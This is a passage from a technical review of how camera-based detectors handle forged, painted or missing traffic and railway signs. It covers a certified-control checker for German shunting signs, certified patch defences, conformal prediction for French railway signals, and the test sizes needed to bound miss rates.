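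Mobileye also says its system gives less weight to a new sign that other cars have not followed. This could expose a forgery on a busy road within minutes, but the first cars to pass would have no earlier traffic to compare against. Drivers ignore plenty of genuine speed limits, so low compliance is poor evidence that a limit is false.

Ma and colleagues tested three programs that search a picture for attack patterns, and found that rejecting more signs also made the recogniser miss genuine ones. The strictest program cut the success rate of false signs to 44%, but the recogniser then detected only 4% of genuine signs. With the most lenient, it detected 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of the attacks succeeded.

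Forged signs are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose a car encounters 10,000 signs that are not on its map, one of them forged, and its check rejects 90% of forgeries and 2% of genuine signs. With these invented numbers, the car would discard about 200 real signs for each forgery it caught, and some of those real signs would be protecting road crews.

The car can require more proof for some signs than for others. Ignoring a real order to slow down at roadworks can kill somebody, whereas obeying a false one mostly causes delay, provided the car doesn't brake hard in fast traffic. The car should accept a higher limit only if the map or a second sign supports it. Under this rule, a forged low limit would still slow the car down, as it would slow most human drivers.

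## A checker for railway shunting signs

A car has little to compare an unfamiliar sign with, but a railway shunting yard, where locomotives move wagons to make up trains, has a short list of signs with fixed designs. A small program can therefore compare a recognition system's reading of a sign with the design itself. Roßbach and Leuschel, at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, wrote such a program and published a first test in 2023 and a larger one, on new images, in 2025. Their work was part of KI-LOK, a project on testing AI for railways that the German government funded from April 2021 to September 2024.

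The program covers three signs. Each is a white disc with a black bar across it, which leaves two white half-circles. The bar is horizontal on Sh0 (stop), at 45 degrees on Sh1 (track free) and vertical on Wn7, which also lets the locomotive pass.

### How certified control works

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks another component's output during operation, usually by interpreting the sensor data for itself. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that this is inadequate for a self-driving car. They say a monitor should be simple enough to verify, step in only when there is real danger, and catch danger in a wide range of conditions. But meeting the last two requirements takes complicated software, for example to tell a snowflake from a fallen branch, so the monitor is no longer simple.

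In their alternative, certified control, the complicated software interprets the sensor data and gives the monitor a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action, the sensor data that support it and, if needed, an interpretation of those data. The sensor signs its data cryptographically, so faulty or malicious software can choose which measurements to include but cannot invent any. The monitor only has to check the certificate, which is much easier than producing it, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one.

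The main example is a car driving through snow. The car's lidar beams bounce off snowflakes, so the software identifies those reflections and leaves them out of the certificate. The monitor then tests whether the remaining points all lie beyond the car's stopping distance, reach across the whole lane, and have only small gaps between them. If so, no obstacle larger than the gaps can be within the stopping distance, because it would have interrupted a beam.

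The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow. They also made the software wrongly discard the reflections from a plastic cable, which stood in for a fallen branch. This left a gap in the certificate, so the monitor rejected it. The monitor had 32 lines of code, which the team proved correct, while the software that prepared the certificates had 2,162 lines including its libraries.

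The Düsseldorf certificate supports a sign reading instead of an action. It contains the camera image, the box that the neural network drew around the sign, and the class it chose. In the snow example, the monitor blocks the car from driving on unless it has a valid certificate. In the shunting yard, a rejection removes the reading, as though the network had reported no sign. That is the right outcome for a false "track free", but rejecting a true "stop" removes the order to stop.

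### The six conditions

The checker cuts the box out of the image, scales it to 206 by 206 pixels, turns it grey and runs a standard algorithm that traces the outlines of shapes, called contours. It then looks for a pair of contours, c₁ and c₂, that could be the two half-circles. A(c) is the area of a contour. The angle σ(c) is the tilt, in degrees from the horizontal, of a straight line fitted through it. Roßbach and Leuschel accept a pair as Sh0 if it meets six conditions:

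1. **Similar area.** (1 − δ₁)·A(c₁) ≤ A(c₂) ≤ (1 + δ₁)·A(c₁), where δ₁ = 0.2. The areas may differ by a fifth.
2. **Similar angle.** (1 − δ₂)·σ(c₁) ≤ σ(c₂) ≤ (1 + δ₂)·σ(c₁), where δ₂ = 0.2. The angles may differ by a fifth too.
3. **Size against the height of the box.** δ₃·h ≤ A(cᵢ) ≤ δ₄·h for both contours, where δ₃ = 0.1 and δ₄ = 0.3. This excludes specks, and shapes that fill the box.
4. **Size against the width of the box.** The same rule with the width w in place of h.
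5. **No overlap.** The two contours have no point in common.
6. **The right angle for the sign.** |σ(cᵢ) − a| ≤ 90·δ₅, where a = 0 and δ₅ = 0.2. Each half-circle may be up to 18 degrees off the expected angle.

For Sh1 the expected angle a is 45 degrees and for Wn7 it is 90. Everything else stays the same.

The size conditions can't be right as printed, because they compare an area with a length. In a box 206 pixels high, they would allow areas of 21 to 62 square pixels, less than 0.2% of the box, so every genuine half-circle would fail. Roßbach and Leuschel probably meant 10% to 30% of the box's area. That range would suit the signs, since half a disc covers 39% of the square around the whole disc and the bar takes some of that away.

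The last condition distinguishes the signs by angle. It accepts angles up to 18 degrees as Sh0, from 27 to 63 as Sh1 and from 72 upwards as Wn7, so no pair of shapes can pass as both "stop" and "track free". If the network classifies a level bar as Sh1, the checker rejects the report.

The condition on similar angles is oddly strict for the stop sign, Sh0. Its tolerance is a fifth of the angle, so it allows 9 degrees of difference at 45 degrees but almost none near zero. If the two half-circles of a slightly crooked Sh0 measure 2 and 4 degrees, the pair fails, though both angles are close to level. This may partly explain why the same checker rejected unexpectedly many genuine stop signs in certain scenes, as Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) report in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*. They do not give the cause, and the program may calculate the angles differently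 from the printed formula.

None of the six conditions tests whether the shapes are half-circles. Two parallel strips of the right size at 45 degrees would pass as Sh1 if the network also reported Sh1. Roßbach and Leuschel accept that their definition lets some wrong images through, and show one that met all six conditions for Sh0 but was not that sign. They add that a limit below 8 degrees in the last condition would have excluded it, but this would also reject more real signs on crooked posts or at awkward camera angles.

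Roßbach and Leuschel have not yet proved that the program applies the six conditions correctly, though they want to and regard this as an easy task for existing verification tools. The contour algorithm comes from a widely used library that nobody has formally verified either. Even a complete proof would show only that the program follows the conditions. Their statement that a correct checker removes all false positives therefore holds only if no wrong image meets those conditions.

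The checker is fast enough. Each check takes about 0.7 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and the network takes 2 to 8 milliseconds to find the signs.

### The test on generated images

Public collections of railway images did not include these signs. According to Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024), in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)*, the project's final report, the team gathered pictures of shunting signs from YouTube videos and Google's image search and labelled them by hand. The dataset was too small to train a network from scratch but large enough to adapt an existing one. They adapted the nano, small and medium versions of the detector YOLOv8, which have 3.2 million, 11.2 million and 25.9 million parameters.

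For the 2025 test, they generated 45,472 images containing 74,935 signs. They altered a small number of pictures of the signs and pasted one to four at a time onto frames of video filmed from locomotives. The alterations were mirroring, speckled noise, blur, a change of brightness, and coarsening by resizing the picture and then restoring its original size. The table shows the counts with and without the checker.

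| | Nano | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by the network | 58,003 | 52,096 | 51,733 |
| Correct, without the checker | 40,563 | 49,052 | 41,598 |
| Wrong, without the checker | 17,440 | 3,044 | 10,135 |
| Correct, with the checker | 32,902 | 39,843 | 37,793 |
| Wrong, with the checker | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct reports that the checker rejected | 7,661 | 9,209 | 3,805 |

The checker accepted 2 of 30,619 wrong reports. Across the three networks, 99.9982% of the reports it accepted were right, so about one in 55,000 was wrong. At that rate, a locomotive's checker that accepted 200 reports a day would accept a wrong one about every nine months.

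The rate would be unlikely to stay the same in a real yard. The 74,935 signs are altered copies of a few pictures, so they vary much less than that many separate photographs would, and real yards contain objects that the test did not. But the images were also harder than ordinary ones, because Roßbach and Leuschel were testing the checker rather than the network and made the alterations strong to provoke mistakes. The strong alterations may also be why the medium network did worse than the small one here, although it had done best on the hand-labelled photographs.

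The scoring adds some doubt, because Leuschel and colleagues counted a report as correct if its class matched that of the nearest pasted sign, however badly the box fitted. Some of the "correct" reports that the checker rejected may have had a box that cut off half the sign. They list shifted boxes and signs that are too small in the picture among the causes of wrong rejections.

The final report also states that the contour method recognised and distinguished the three signs in 100% of cases in all tests, given sufficient picture quality. That condition matters, because in the 2025 test the checker rejected 19% of the correct reports from each of the nano and small networks and 9% of those from the medium network.

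Real pictures would be a better test, and railway data are slowly becoming available. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) presents the first public benchmark suite for railway perception. Its five tasks are finding tracks, finding objects, marking vegetation, following several objects at once, and estimating the train's own movement from video. None is specifically about telling signs apart.

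### Recall over all the signs

A checker that rejects correct reports must lower recall. Roßbach and Leuschel define recall over all signs, but their published figures, such as 0.71 for the nano network, leave out signs that the network misread. The figures for runs with the checker also leave out signs whose reports the checker rejected.

Subtracting the number of reports from the number of signs gives 16,932 signs that the nano network never reported, 22,839 for the small network and 23,202 for the medium one. Dividing the correct reports by the sum of the correct reports and these unreported signs reproduces all six published figures. The right-hand column divides the correct reports by all 74,935 signs instead.

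| Network | Checker | Calculation that gives the published recall | Recall over all signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | No | 40,563 / (40,563 + 16,932) = 0.71 | 40,563 / 74,935 = 0.54 |
| Nano | Yes | 32,902 / (32,902 + 16,932) = 0.66 | 32,902 / 74,935 = 0.44 |
| Small | No | 49,052 / (49,052 + 22,839) = 0.68 | 49,052 / 74,935 = 0.65 |
| Small | Yes | 39,843 / (39,843 + 22,839) = 0.64 | 39,843 / 74,935 = 0.53 |
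| Medium | No | 41,598 / (41,598 + 23,202) = 0.64 | 41,598 / 74,935 = 0.56 |
| Medium | Yes | 37,793 / (37,793 + 23,202) = 0.62 | 37,793 / 74,935 = 0.50 |

According to the published figures, the checker lowers recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. Measured over all the signs, it lowers recall by 5 to 12 points. The subtraction assumes that each report belongs to a different sign. If the network sometimes reported one sign twice, the true recall is even lower.

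The difference affects the conclusion too. Roßbach and Leuschel report that the checker improved the F-score, 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R, for some of the networks. They give a rise from 0.70 to 0.79 for the nano network and from 0.71 to 0.77 for the medium one. With recall calculated over all the signs, the F-score stays at 0.61 for the nano network, rises from 0.66 to 0.67 for the medium one, and falls from 0.77 to 0.69 for the small one. They do say that the purpose of the work was to remove dangerous wrong reports, not to improve the score, and the way recall is calculated does not affect the counts of wrong reports.

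The 2023 paper did calculate recall over all the signs. In that test, on 43,638 signs in 28,283 images, the checker lowered the nano network's recall from 0.58 to 0.50. On the same basis, the loss grew from eight or nine points to ten in the later test, although it appears to shrink to five if one compares the recall figures in the two publications. Leuschel and colleagues write in the final report that improvements to the algorithm had reduced the loss of recall to a minimum. The counts published for the two tests don't support that, although the images were different and the second set may have been harder.

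Roßbach and Leuschel aimed to reduce wrong reports considerably without significantly increasing misses. On these images, the checker did reduce wrong reports considerably. It is hard to say that it met the second aim, because it discarded nearly one in five correct reports from two of the three networks. They did not publish the rejections for each sign, so readers can't tell from the article how many were stop signs. If a third were, the nano network alone lost about 2,550 stop-sign reports.

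### Paint on the bar

The article lists occlusions among the effects the altered pictures were meant to simulate, but none of the alterations covers any part of a sign. Blur, noise and darkness affect the whole picture evenly, so they weaken both half-circles alike. Paint usually lands on one side or runs across the bar, and the conditions are sensitive to that kind of damage. Nobody has tested the checker on a vandalised sign, so the analysis below is inferred from the conditions.

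White paint over the black bar would join the two half-circles into one shape, so the checker would find no pair and reject the sign. Black paint running across the bar could cut the half-circles into pieces with the wrong sizes and angles. A dark sticker at the edge of one half-circle makes it smaller than the other, and the checker rejects the pair once their sizes differ by more than a fifth. As a half-circle fills at most 30% of the box, a sticker covering about 6% of the box would be enough. A sticker entirely inside a half-circle might do no harm, because the outline stays intact.

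The network would probably handle stickered signs better than the checker. If it is as robust to randomly placed stickers as the Munich classifiers were, it would still read many stickered signs correctly, but the checker would reject those readings. A small sticker on a stop sign would then make the system miss a sign that the network alone would have read correctly.

Taking more pictures helps the checker with a sign that is too small at first, but not with paint, which is in every frame.

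Jackson and colleagues had a similar problem on the road. In a second certificate scheme, their monitor used image processing to check that the lane lines reported by the software were there. It rejected one correct report because the right-hand line was badly faded. They think certified control only exposes such a problem, because good evidence of a lane needs well-drawn lines, and that self-driving cars may need better road markings. A designer willing to rely on poor lines can relax the check.

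Designers could also relax the shunting checker, but the looser limits would apply to every detection from the network. If the areas could differ by half instead of a fifth, many stickered signs would pass, but so would more pairs of shapes that are not signs.

Another option is to treat every rejected report as a possible stop sign, since it still comes with a box and a picture showing where the network found something. This would make the locomotive stop at the vandalised Sh0, but in the 2025 test it would also have meant a stop for 43% of the nano network's reports, 27% of the medium network's and 24% of the small network's. Three out of four of the small network's rejected reports were correct, so a rejection is poor evidence that a report was wrong. The shares would probably be lower on real video, since the test images were made to be difficult.

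The system could run fewer checks by skipping stop signs and checking only the two signs that let the locomotive pass. A painted Sh0 would then still stop the locomotive as long as the network recognised it. However, the checker would not catch any false stops, and Gruteser and colleagues found that their network produced many of them.

The checker cannot detect tampering that produces a proper-looking sign. If somebody turned the disc of a stop sign by 45 degrees, the network would classify it as Sh1 and all six conditions would hold. A forged Sh1 plate would also pass. The checker doesn't test whether a sign applies to the locomotive's own track, which the 2023 paper explicitly leaves aside.

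It is unclear whether the method can go much beyond these three signs. Leuschel and colleagues applied it to another task in the same project, checking the direction of the track ahead in the network's output, but they do not consider it promising for other kinds of signs and objects. Two half-circles at a fixed angle are unusually easy to describe in a few inequalities. A road sign with a number would need a checker that can tell a 3 from an 8, and simple image processing that can do this on a clean 30 would probably fail on one altered with paint.

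The checker receives no certificate for a sign that the network does not report, so it "can not verify a non-existing AI result", as Roßbach and Leuschel write. In their test, the nano network and the checker together failed to report 42,033 signs correctly. The network had never reported 16,932 of these, had misread 17,440, and had read 7,661 correctly before the checker rejected them. For the small and medium networks, unreported signs were by far the largest group.

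Better training can shrink that group. Roßbach and Leuschel also suggest giving the locomotive the expected positions of signs, so that when one is missing it could brake or respond as it would to Sh0. They didn't study this, and it doesn't fully solve the problem of rejected signs either. In a simulation with known signal positions, Gruteser and colleagues found that wrong rejections could still lead a train past a stop signal.

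## Attempts to guarantee that no sign was missed

The Düsseldorf checker has nothing to examine when the network draws no box. Confirming that the scene contains no sign requires searching the whole image, not just one patch. This repeats the network's search and can miss the same sign.

Even a perfect search could establish only that no sign is visible. The car needs to know whether the road authority has put up a sign for this stretch of road, and someone may have covered, knocked down or stolen it.

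It is easier to guarantee that no obstacle was missed, because laser points like those in the certificate of Jackson and colleagues are positive evidence that a lane is clear. A lidar could similarly show that no sign stands at the roadside, since its beams would reach the hedge behind. This would be of little use, because the lidar can't show whether a sign belongs there. Removing a boulder from the road ends the danger, but a junction is just as dangerous after someone removes its stop sign.

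Researchers have used proof, calibration and counting to try to limit how often a detector misses something. None of the work below was designed for vandalised road signs, and some of it concerns railway signals or obstacles.

### An alarm for hidden objects

The proofs deal with patches. A patch is a region of the picture, such as the area of a sticker, where an attacker may set the pixels to anything. Xiang and Mittal (2021) describe *DetectorGuard* as the first general framework that gives object detectors a provable defence against patches that hide objects.

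DetectorGuard runs two programs on the same picture. One is an ordinary detector, which is accurate but easy to attack. The other only estimates, for each position, whether some object is there. It bases each estimate on a small window of pixels, so a patch can corrupt only a few estimates. If the windows are r pixels wide and start every s pixels, a patch p pixels wide touches at most

(p + r − 1) / s

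windows in a row, rounded up. A patch of 32 pixels, with windows 33 pixels wide starting every 8 pixels, touches no more than 8 of the roughly 50 windows across a picture 416 pixels wide. The program then combines the estimates so that a few corrupted ones cannot outweigh the rest.

In the last step, DetectorGuard compares the two results and raises an alert if the second program finds evidence of an object where the detector has drawn no box. For every object that passes the proof, DetectorGuard either detects part of the object or raises an alert, whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

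An alert would be useful in a car because it explicitly signals that something may have been missed. But the system raised false alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of unaltered photographs, depending on the detector and the set of photographs. If video frames behaved like separate photographs, even the 1.4% rate would mean a false alert every three or four seconds at twenty frames a second.

DetectorGuard also doesn't guarantee that it identifies the object correctly. This matters little when a car approaches another vehicle, because the car should brake for any large object. Xiang and Mittal mention that the label does matter for traffic signs, and suggest passing the detected box to a separate robust classifier.

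### How masking yields a proof

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, found a simpler method that protects more objects, certifies the label too and needs no alerts. It works with any detector and doesn't need to know the size, shape or position of the patch:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the picture.
2. For each line, black out everything on one side and run the detector on the rest. Then do the same with the other side. This makes 120 masked pictures.
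3. Run the detector on the complete picture as well.
4. Discard any box from a masked picture if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the complete picture, since both probably show the same object. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap heavily.

Unless the patch is very large, at least one line across the picture passes beside it. Blacking out the patch's side of that line removes every pixel the attacker controls, so the detector gives the same answer on the rest of the picture as it would without an attack. If it finds the object there, no design printed on the patch can prevent the detection.

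The attacker could still try to exploit the fourth step by making the detector draw a false box that swallows the good one. The proof rules this out with a short calculation. Let G be the area of the real object, B the area of the good box, and O the part of that box that lies outside the object. A false box that swallows the good one must contain more than 0.6·B of it, and at most O of that lies outside the object. The false box therefore covers more than

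(0.6·B − O) / G

of the real object. With G = 10,000 pixels, B = 4,000 and O = 200, this is 22%. The attacker can only get rid of the good box by supplying another one that also marks the object.

To certify an object, a program checks every position that a patch of a given size could take. It certifies the object only if, for each position, at least one masked image is free of the patch and yields a good enough box.

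### The share of objects covered

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with two detectors, YOLOR and Swin, on two collections of everyday photographs, VOC (20 kinds of object) and COCO (80 kinds). The patch was a square covering 1% of the picture. The table shows the percentage of all objects they could certify. The last column gives the corresponding figure for DetectorGuard, which does not certify the label.

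| Photographs and detector | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it | DetectorGuard, patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 | 10.4 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 2.4 |

The method lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by about one percentage point. Somebody who wants to hide a sign will usually put the sticker on the sign itself, and when the patch is on the object, the method can guarantee detection for fewer than one object in four. Part of this shortfall is unrelated to attacks, because the researchers set the detectors to find 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% of those in COCO when there is no patch.

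The certified share is also a worst-case figure, calculated as if the attacker could give every pixel any value. Printing and daylight limit what a real sticker can do, so an uncertified object isn't necessarily easy to hide. The test is lenient in one respect, because it counts an object as found if the final box covers any part of it.

Road signs would be harder than most of these objects because they are small. In a picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a patch covering 1% of the area is a square 96 pixels wide. With the example camera used earlier for measuring signs, a stop sign is that wide only when it is less than 8 metres away. From farther off, the patch can cover the whole sign, and then nothing can be proved. Nearly half of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, so Xiang and colleagues have the same problem with them.

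A real sticker would shrink in the picture along with the sign, which makes the task fairer, but the lines are then too far apart. The vertical lines are about 41 pixels apart and the horizontal ones about 23, while a stop sign 20 metres away is 38 pixels wide. Usually only one vertical line and one or two horizontal lines would cross it. A mask helps only if its line passes beside the sticker and leaves enough of the sign to recognise, and with so few lines there may be no such mask. Adding lines or enlarging a section of the picture might help, but would need more computing. The 120 extra runs already require eight graphics processors and other optimisations to reach 25 pictures a second.

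The number of patches matters as much as their size. With two patches on the object, each covering 0.5% of the picture, combining pairs of masks gave a certified share of 5.1%. This is an estimate based on 200 photographs and about one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, because there are too many pairs to check them all. Several stickers count as one patch if a single rectangle encloses them, but stickers spread over a sign, like those in the RP2 attack, need a rectangle about as large as the sign.

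Speed limits pose a further problem that more computing cannot solve. When the method blacks out half of an object, the detector sometimes confuses similar kinds, such as a motorbike and a bicycle. If a sticker covers the first digit of a German 30 sign, blacking out the sticker makes the sign indistinguishable from an 80. The car could then detect a speed limit sign but be unable to read the limit.

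### The certificate stays in the laboratory

ObjectSeeker can show that a detector is hard to fool, but it does not certify any individual finding that no sign is present. Its certification program needs a labelled picture in which a person has marked every object. It checks those objects one by one, and the result describes the test set. A car on the road has no such labels and runs only the masking steps. When these produce no box, the car cannot tell whether the scene is empty or contains one of the many objects that the proof does not cover.

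*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to redraw the picture, replacing the patch with harmless content. In tests on photographs of people, it restored detections that several hiding attacks had suppressed. These experiments cover only the attacks tested, whereas a proof covers all attacks within its assumptions. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certifying pictures after deployment, when they already contain a patch. If that succeeds for detectors, it would remove one of the main limits described above.

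All of these methods need part of the sign to be visible. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover the entire object, reasoning that not even a human can detect something completely invisible. This limit is sensible for research on stickers, but it leaves out signs completely covered by a bin bag.

### Conformal prediction for railway signals

Conformal prediction measures a detector's mistakes on a set of labelled examples and adds a safety margin, without assuming anything about how the detector works or what kinds of mistake it makes. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to light signals on French railways, where a camera system could help drivers on secondary lines.

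They took 3,414 pictures from 41 videos filmed on French trains and marked all 3,508 visible signals by hand. The basic procedure is short:

1. Run the detector on a calibration set of n signals that it finds.
2. For each signal, measure how many pixels the detector's box falls short on its worst side.
3. Sort these errors from small to large. For a promise of 90%, take the error at position 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up.
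4. From then on, widen every box by that many pixels on each side.

With 999 calibration signals, the margin is the 900th smallest error. If that is 12 pixels, each new box grows by 12 pixels on every side. The guarantee rests on one assumption, exchangeability, meaning that the new signal could have been any member of the calibration set, like a card from the same shuffled pack. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the margin.

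With this kind of margin, the widened boxes met the guarantee, containing the whole signal in 92% to 99% of cases. For the detector YOLOv5m, after extra training on railway pictures, the boxes had to be only about a third wider and taller than the originals.

But the calculation includes only signals that the detector found, so a detector that reports only the easiest signals does well on this test. YOLOv5m had the smallest margins because it reported few boxes and those were accurate. Its average precision, the usual measure of overall accuracy, was 0.36, compared with 0.42 for DETR after similar training and 0.45 for DiffusionDet without any.

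### When no margin is wide enough

Andéol and colleagues therefore also tried a promise for the whole picture, which does include misses. For each picture, they calculated the loss, the share of its signals that the widened boxes fail to cover. A picture without signals has a loss of 0, and a picture with one undetected signal and no boxes has a loss of 1. The method, conformal risk control, looks for the smallest margin λ for which

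n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.1,

where R(λ) is the average loss over n calibration pictures. The expected loss on a new picture is then at most 10%.

No margin met the condition for the original versions of YOLOv5m and DETR. A box can be widened until it covers a missed signal elsewhere in the picture, but only if the detector drew a box in that picture. The condition allows a total loss of 190 across the 1,914 calibration pictures, so each detector must have drawn no box in at least 191 pictures that contained a signal, or about one picture in ten.

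Extra training brought the target within reach, but the resulting guarantee can be weak. To cover whole signals, YOLOv5m's boxes had to be made about 13 times as wide and high, while DiffusionDet's needed only 2.5 to 3.2 times, depending on how the margin was calculated. A box enlarged 13 times may cover a missed signal by accident. Because the method ignores false positives, it counts as a success if a detector mistakes a lamp for a signal and the enlarged box covers the real signal beside it. The guarantee then means only that there is a signal somewhere in a large part of the image, which is little help in deciding whether a train should stop.

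The guarantee is also limited to 90%. Conformal prediction could in principle guarantee more, but the formula requires 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration pictures, to be no larger than the permitted loss. A permitted loss of one in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration pictures, and with exactly that many, the detector must not miss any signal in them. Andéol and colleagues doubt that the method alone can reach risk levels low enough for railways, and describe it as a complement to careful training.

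### Tampered signals and the shuffled pack

The guarantee depends on new signals resembling the calibration signals, but vandalism changes signals after calibration. Suppose one signal in twenty on a line has paint on it, and the detector misses all of these but finds the others 90% of the time. The overall success rate is then 85.5%, and the rate for painted signals is zero. The formula cannot reveal this because it does not use the new signals' true positions.

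Adding tampered signs to the calibration set doesn't solve this by itself, because the guarantee is an average over all signs and most signs are clean. At the 1.5% rate of vandalism in Utah's drive-by pictures, a detector could miss every vandalised sign and use only a small part of its 10% allowance for missed signs. A guarantee for painted signs needs a calibration set of painted signs. Even then, it covers only the kinds of paint in the set, and an attacker who knows the detector can choose a different kind.

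Andéol and colleagues picked their frames by running an existing detector over about sixty hours of video, with a low threshold so that it would react to anything resembling a signal. They then marked every signal in those frames by hand. This saved them from looking through all the video themselves, but it left out every frame in which the detector found nothing. The hardest signals, including covered ones, are probably underrepresented, so the measured share of misses is likely to be too low.

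### How many signs a test needs

The simplest evidence is a long test without a miss. Suppose a system misses each sign with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it misses none of N signs is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean test, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true miss rate were above 3/N, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. Testers can then state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N. To show that a system misses fewer than one sign in 10,000, they need about 30,000 signs without a miss. After a single miss they need about 47,000 signs in total, and after two about 63,000.

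Conformal prediction needs only 9,999 clean examples for the same rate because its guarantee is weaker. The guaranteed rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse rate. The 95% bound protects against most unlucky sets.

A test of 30,000 signs would be large but possible, since that is about a third of the state-run signs in Utah. A test of 30,000 vandalised signs would not be possible there, because the drive-by survey found only about 1,500 in the whole state. If a car read all 1,500 correctly, the testers could claim a miss rate below 3/1,500, or one in 500. A sample of 30,000 signs of all kinds would include about 450 vandalised ones at the rate found in Utah. If the car read every sign in that sample, the testers could claim a miss rate below one in 10,000 for signs in general, but only below one in 150 for vandalised signs.

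These numbers also assume that the software does not change. If the developers correct a fault after a miss and repeat the test on the same signs, a result with no misses shows only that the software now recognises those signs. Strictly, the count has to restart from zero, on new signs, for each new version.

The testers must also know where all the signs are. If they make their list by marking signs in the recorded pictures, it will leave out any stolen sign, and the system's failure to report that sign will not count as a miss. To count it, they need an independent list, such as the authority's inventory.

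### Why thirty thousand frames are not enough

Video makes it easy to collect many images of signs, but the formula uses the number of independent encounters. Groß and colleagues' series of ten pictures showed that errors strongly tend to repeat from one frame of a sign to the next.

At 75 frames per sign, as on a 50-metre approach at 30 mph, 30,000 frames contain only 400 signs. If the frames of a sign succeed or fail together, the test supports a miss rate of 3/400, or one in 133, rather than one in 10,000. Frames are usually only partly dependent, but counting signs is the careful choice. Even separate signs can share a cause of error, for example if the same crew painted them on the same night or the testers recorded them on one sunny afternoon.

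*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine et al., 2020) turns such concerns into a standard of about 50 recommendations for a system that reads railway signals. Two of them require independent samples and the same mix of cases as in operation. Another is to keep nearly identical frames from appearing in both the training set and the test set, because the system would then be tested on pictures it has practically seen before and its results would be too good.

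They also ask what could change the picture between the signal lamp and the camera chip. For the height of the sun, they describe a check that compares the test pictures with a required distribution, allowing an error of at most 10% in each category. The same check could cover paint, stickers and broken lamps. Picard and colleagues mention that signals can be hidden or damaged, but their example task starts after detection. The program receives a picture with a box around the signal and only has to tell which lights are on, so the task does not cover missed signals.

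### Multiplying the cameras

Railways need far smaller error rates than a test can demonstrate. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, studied driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. They use a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for failing to report an obstacle. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take a test of 30 million hours with no missed obstacles, or about 3,400 years for one train running continuously.

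They therefore calculate the rate from the parts of the system. Each detection module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If either reports an obstacle, the module does too. Three such modules run in parallel, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track, so a dangerous miss happens only if all six channels miss the same obstacle.

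The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle, or a badly degraded picture, occurs twice a day, which is once every twelve hours. If the channels fail independently, one module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of obstacles, and the complete system fails at a rate of

1/12 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is about 300 times better than required. A single module's rate would be hundreds of times too high, whether it is the roughly 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour that the same formula gives or the 6 × 10⁻⁵ that the paper prints.

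Almost all of the improvement depends on the assumption that the channels miss obstacles independently. Suppose one channel miss in a hundred has a cause that affects all six channels at once, such as an obstacle of the same colour as the track bed. All six then miss 0.04% of obstacles, and the system fails at about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times the tolerable rate. To stay within the limit, no more than about one miss in 33,000 may have a shared cause, however many cameras are added.

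Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares the two channels. For each picture, a program works out which pixels each channel relied on, and the test checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its design. The test would reveal two channels that work in the same way. Passing it is weaker evidence that they fail on different obstacles, because two channels can rely on different parts of a dark object on a dark track and both miss it.

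They also want to find kinds of obstacle that the network has never learned. In their method, testers draw random pictures of obstacles from a large database until they have seen every type the network knows, then continue until a further, unknown type would very probably have turned up. If the unknown type makes up a share u of the database, it takes about 3/u draws to be 95% sure of seeing it. But a type that is missing from the database will never turn up, so the method could reveal a weakness to painted signs only if the database included them.

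### Fog, paint and an empty post

Gleirscher and colleagues name fog, snow and sandstorms as the remaining shared cause of failure. They expect the cameras to detect these conditions on their own, since fog produces a series of shapeless images. The system then reports a fault and the train stops.

Paint on a sign also affects every camera at once, but the pictures are sharp and detailed, so no camera reports a fault. Radar and lidar, which Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding to detect obstacles, can't read a painted-over number either. If the sign is gone, all six channels correctly detect no sign.

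The next table applies the methods to three kinds of tampering. The entries follow from how the methods work, and nobody has tested the methods on such signs.

| Method | Number painted over | Sign covered with a bag | Sign removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified patch defence | Can guarantee that the car finds the sign if enough of it is visible, but not the number | No guarantee | No guarantee |
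| Conformal prediction | Holds for painted signs only after calibration on similar ones | Holds only if the calibration set includes covered signs that somebody marked | A missing sign never enters the calculation |
| Test without a miss | Limits the miss rate to 3 divided by the number of painted signs tested | The same, if the testers know which signs are covered | Counts as a miss only with an independent list of signs |
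| Several cameras | All lose the number | All see the bag | All see nothing |

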